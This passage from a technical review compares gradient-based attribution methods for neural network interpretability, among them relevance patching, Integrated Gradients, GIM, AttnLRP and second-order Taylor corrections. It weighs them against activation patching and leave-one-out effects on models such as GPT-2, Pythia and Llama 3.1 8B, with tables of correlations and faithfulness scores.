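| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
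| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

Relevance patching was closer to the measured effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Attribution patching already did well on attention outputs in six of the models, which left less room for improvement. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model, but with only one model that large, we can't tell whether size was the cause.

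A few components may account for the largest gains. Correlation is sensitive to extreme values, so one very poor estimate can pull it close to zero even if the others are accurate. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is especially unreliable at the first MLP layer, which works like an extension of the token embedding. Correlation also ignores scale, so these figures are evidence only for the relative sizes of the estimates.

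### Circuits of features and neurons

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with Integrated Gradients on a different task, in which Pythia-70M has to make a verb agree with its subject. They scored both neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Each method ranked the units on 300 examples, and the highest-ranked units formed a circuit. To test a circuit on 100 further examples, they set every unit outside it to its average value and calculated

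faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with the full model − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Relevance patching was about as faithful as Integrated Gradients with ten steps, although it needs only one backward pass. It was more faithful for circuits of neurons.

Arora and colleagues found a clearer advantage for relevance patching in Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than a hundred times larger. They used four versions of the agreement task, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by relevance patching were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and disabling them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Integrated Gradients with ten steps needed more neurons. Relevance patching also did better in almost every other setting, though not for autoencoder features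 of the residual stream.

The choice of unit made an even larger difference. Many earlier studies treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead scored the values just before the block's last linear layer, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

They also checked that the neurons they found affected the model's answers. For 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they picked one highly ranked neuron associated with state capitals and multiplied its activation by different factors. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

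### How much the activation function contributes

These results don't show that f(z)/z is a better multiplier than f′(z), because neither paper tests the activation rule separately. Relevance patching also changes the backward pass at normalisation layers and any gates, and Arora and colleagues' version treats the attention weights as fixed too.

When an MLP block's output is patched, this rule for activation functions can affect the estimate only through later MLP blocks, because the patch comes after the block's own activation functions. Only the final LayerNorm and linear layers come between the last block's output and the logits, so any improvement there must come from the normalisation rule.

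There is stronger evidence from a method that leaves the activation function alone. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, proposed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which keeps the ordinary derivative at GELU and SiLU but makes three other changes to the backward pass:

- it freezes the number by which each normalisation layer divides;
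- it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, as in attention and gates;
- it recalculates the softmax in attention at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even.

The changes were tested separately and in combination by replacing tokens in order of attribution and measuring the average relative drop in the output, where a larger drop is better. The table gives the results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, averaged over five models with one to three billion parameters each.

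| Changes to the backward pass | Average drop in output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Frozen normalisation | 0.36 |
| Halved products | 0.47 |
| Softmax temperature | 0.30 |
| Frozen normalisation and softmax temperature | 0.31 |
| Halved products and softmax temperature | 0.47 |
| Frozen normalisation and halved products | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.66 |

Together, freezing the normalisation and halving the products more than doubled the drop, without changing the multiplier at the activation function. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, these two changes again did as well as all three.

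Halving matters because the errors from products compound. Gradient × Input counts a product twice, and Arora and colleagues prove that this doubles the attribution at every gated MLP block whose SiLU factor is frozen. A path through three such blocks therefore receives eight times its proper share, while a path that skips them receives the right amount, which distorts the ranking as well as the total.

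Halving the gradient is only approximately right for a single component. If a patch changes only one factor of a product, the ordinary gradient is exact and halving it makes the estimate too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that one component may affect the two factors unequally and call the rule an oversimplification.

Their wider comparison includes most of the multipliers discussed so far. These are averages over six datasets for Llama 3.1 8B:

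| Method | Drop when the highest-ranked tokens go first (higher is better) | Drop when the lowest-ranked tokens go first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.50 |

AttnLRP uses the ratio of output to input at SiLU, and GIM uses the derivative, but their results are almost the same. Both correct for normalisation and products, and both score far higher than the three methods that usually don't. This suggests that the treatment of the activation function accounts for little of the gain, though the two methods also treat the softmax differently. DeepLIFT's low scores are weak evidence against the reference slope, because standard DeepLIFT software lacks rules for some of a transformer's operations, and Captum's version uses the ordinary derivative for SiLU,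 Llama's activation function.

Token replacement is also a different test from activation patching. A direct test would be to apply the rules of relevance patching one at a time and compare each version with the measured effects of activation patching.

### Curvature before and after the neuron

Zhang and Wang approach the problem from the error of attribution patching. They argue that most of this error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For a neuron with summed input z and output a = f(z), the curvature of the score M has a part of each kind:

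d²M/dz² = M″(a) · f′(z)² + M′(a) · f″(z)

The first term comes from everything after the neuron, and the second from the neuron's own activation function.

In three families of models, the total curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ², where δ is the patch size, gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

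But this comparison leaves out M′(a). The neuron's own contribution to the curvature is M′(a) · f″(z), and M′(a) varies greatly between neurons because some affect the score much more than others. A weak correlation with f″(z) alone can therefore occur even when the local contribution is large. A correction without M′(a) also ignores this variation.

Another of their results suggests that the activation function does matter when the patch comes before it. Correcting for the full curvature reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent when they patched a neuron's summed input, which still has to pass through the neuron's activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent when they patched its output, which already has.

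For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's conclusion is safer. A head's output has no activation function of its own, so any error in the estimate must arise in later layers, and correcting for curvature removed 72 to 90 per cent of it. Those layers still contain activation functions, as well as normalisation and attention, and this doesn't establish which of them causes the error.

### The second-order correction

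Their correction keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The matrix would be too large to compute, but only the product Hδ is necessary. The software calculates the gradient, multiplies it by δ, and differentiates the result once more. This takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

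Adding one correction term doesn't make the estimate accurate when a patch starts in a flat region. For the sigmoid whose summed input goes from −10 to 10, the ordinary estimate of the change in output is 0.0009 and the corrected one is 0.01, while the true change is almost 1. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid rises to 0.86. For smooth functions, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

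The error was measured on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks included identifying indirect objects and factual recall, where a random token replaced one token of the prompt. Integrated Gradients here changes one component at a time, in ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated Gradients | GIM |
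|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |

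On Pythia-410M's indirect objects, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Using five steps reduced the error below attribution patching's. Elsewhere the correction helped, and five steps were about as accurate as ten steps of Integrated Gradients and took about as much compute. The comparison omits relevance patching because it scores components at a different level of detail.

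On the factual tasks, two ways of approximating the integral in this version of Integrated Gradients stop at nearly the same error, about 41 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 64 per cent for Pythia-410M. This is puzzling because the method should match patching, apart from the error of replacing the integral with a sum. If the number of steps were the problem, the two approximations would probably have different errors. Some other difference between the estimates and the measured patches seems to remain, and curvature doesn't explain it.

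The correction can also change which components an experimenter selects. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. On a task about comparing years, attribution patching found 70 per cent of the five most important heads without the correction and 83 per cent with it.

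Unlike attribution patching, this correction needs a separate calculation for each component, so the compute it takes is a serious objection. Patching an attention head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so for heads the correction is slower than the experiment it approximates. Zhang and Wang report that it needed between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the largest models, compared with about 25 GPU-days for Integrated Gradients, but direct patching is the more relevant comparison.

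They suggest saving time by correcting only unreliable estimates, which they detect with the score

|δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M · δ|)

But the numerator of this score is twice the size of the one-step correction, so calculating the score already gives that correction. Selecting components this way can therefore save time only on the version with several steps. A newer method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the measured errors to adjust the other estimates.

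### One component or many

GIM did much worse than attribution patching in Zhang and Wang's test, with significantly larger error on 12 of 13 tasks. This is probably because Edin and colleagues designed GIM to predict what happens when several components change together, whereas patching a single head changes only one.

Their main example is a kind of redundancy in attention. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and identical value vectors, and a third token with a different value vector has almost no weight. Lowering the first token's raw attention score moves its weight to the second token, and the head's output stays the same. Only lowering both scores changes it. The gradient for a raw score sⱼ is

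∂M/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where aₖ is the attention weight of token k and gₖ is the gradient of M with respect to that weight. If every token with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences cancel and the gradient is close to 0. At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third token then has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing.

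Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input. A gradient of 0 is still correct for a patch that changes only one of these scores. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the causal question, and say that GIM relies on the naive assumption that a change always affects all the interacting scores.

Joint effects suit circuit discovery, because testing a circuit means replacing everything outside it at once. *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, keeps a growing share of a model's connections, replaces the rest with values from a second prompt, and calculates the faithfulness at each size. It then reports the average faithfulness, where higher is better, and the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because replacing connections that count against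 the answer can raise the score above the full model's.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over five tasks are:

| How the method computes the gradient | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, path between inputs | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, path between activations | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Relevance patching | Not reported | 0.08 |
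| GIM | 1.66 | 0.11 |

The ordinary gradient ties for first place on one measure and comes last on the other. One of these measures uses only the size of each attribution, so a method gains nothing from getting the sign right. Edin and colleagues object that it even penalises methods for finding connections with a negative effect. The other measure, average faithfulness, does depend on the sign. GIM scored highest on it over all the models they tested, at 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better version of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient.

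Relevance patching had the lowest distance on three of the five tasks in this benchmark, but two of those were ties, and its average was no better than the ordinary gradient's. Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method on the benchmark, but they reported only the best of several variants. Its large advantage on individual neurons therefore doesn't carry over to connections between whole heads and MLP blocks.

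### Removing one token

Similar problems arise for input tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares attributions with leave-one-out effects, meaning the change in the logit when a single token is masked. The model is BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST and IMDB. The table also gives each method's result on a cumulative test, which measures the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

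| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Cumulative gap, SST | Cumulative gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The two versions of LRP differ in how they handle attention, so the activation function can't explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.52 on SST. The paper attributes the gap mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule. If the raw attention scores are all large but similar, the softmax derivative is a poor guide to how much the weights would shift if one token were removed. In the paper's tests, switching off the softmax rule one layer at a time improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers.

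Attention redundancy may also explain why a method that ignores attention scores loses little accuracy in a test that removes one token at a time. When other tokens compensate, changing one attention score has little effect.

The paper's second diagnosis is that AttnLRP divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product, which makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the attributions are 6, 6 and 12 if the first two numbers are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number in either order, because setting any of them to 0 reduces the product from 24 to 0.

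The paper tests this in a trained network, a small attention model for handwritten digits with the softmax removed so that its matrices can be multiplied in either order without changing the output. AttnLRP's attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both orders, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. An implementation-invariant method can therefore fail to predict the effect of removing a feature.

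Leave-one-out scores also imperfectly predict the effect of removing many tokens. On IMDB, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant tokens about twice as well as leave-one-out did. Reviews often make the same point several times, so removing one word may change the model's output little even when the words that make that point have a large effect together.

### Agreement between methods

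Two methods can do equally well on such tests and still select different components. Li and Subramani applied relevance patching and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, in five models. On the same example, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

Li and Subramani then built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either, and 16 per cent for individual neurons. Circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent of their components when both were built with Integrated Gradients, so in this experiment changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

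The methods also select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma 2 models, over 90 per cent of the components that Integrated Gradients selected were MLP blocks. Disabling the circuit that Integrated Gradients found for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. For relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points, so its circuits were somewhat more specific to their tasks.

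*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports much closer agreement. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, relevance patching and Integrated Gradients with eight steps shared 44 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons for subject–verb agreement. The choice of reference also made little difference. Multiplying by the neuron's activation instead of its change between two prompts left the order of the top 50 the same, and the two top-1,024 lists shared 944 neurons.

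The two studies compare very different parts of the ranking. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, so the top 50 are fewer than one in 2,000, whereas Li and Subramani began with the top tenth. By the end of training, this behaviour is also concentrated in very few of Pythia-1b's neurons, so any reasonable method can find them easily. The 16 highest-ranked neurons accounted for 12 to 18 per cent of the effect of the larger set of 1,024 early in training, and 52 to 65 per cent at the end.

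A short list of candidates also takes little compute to check. The syntactic study used attribution only to propose neurons, then intervened on them. It found that 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the model's agreement behaviour, and all 18 neurons were among the top 35 under both methods.
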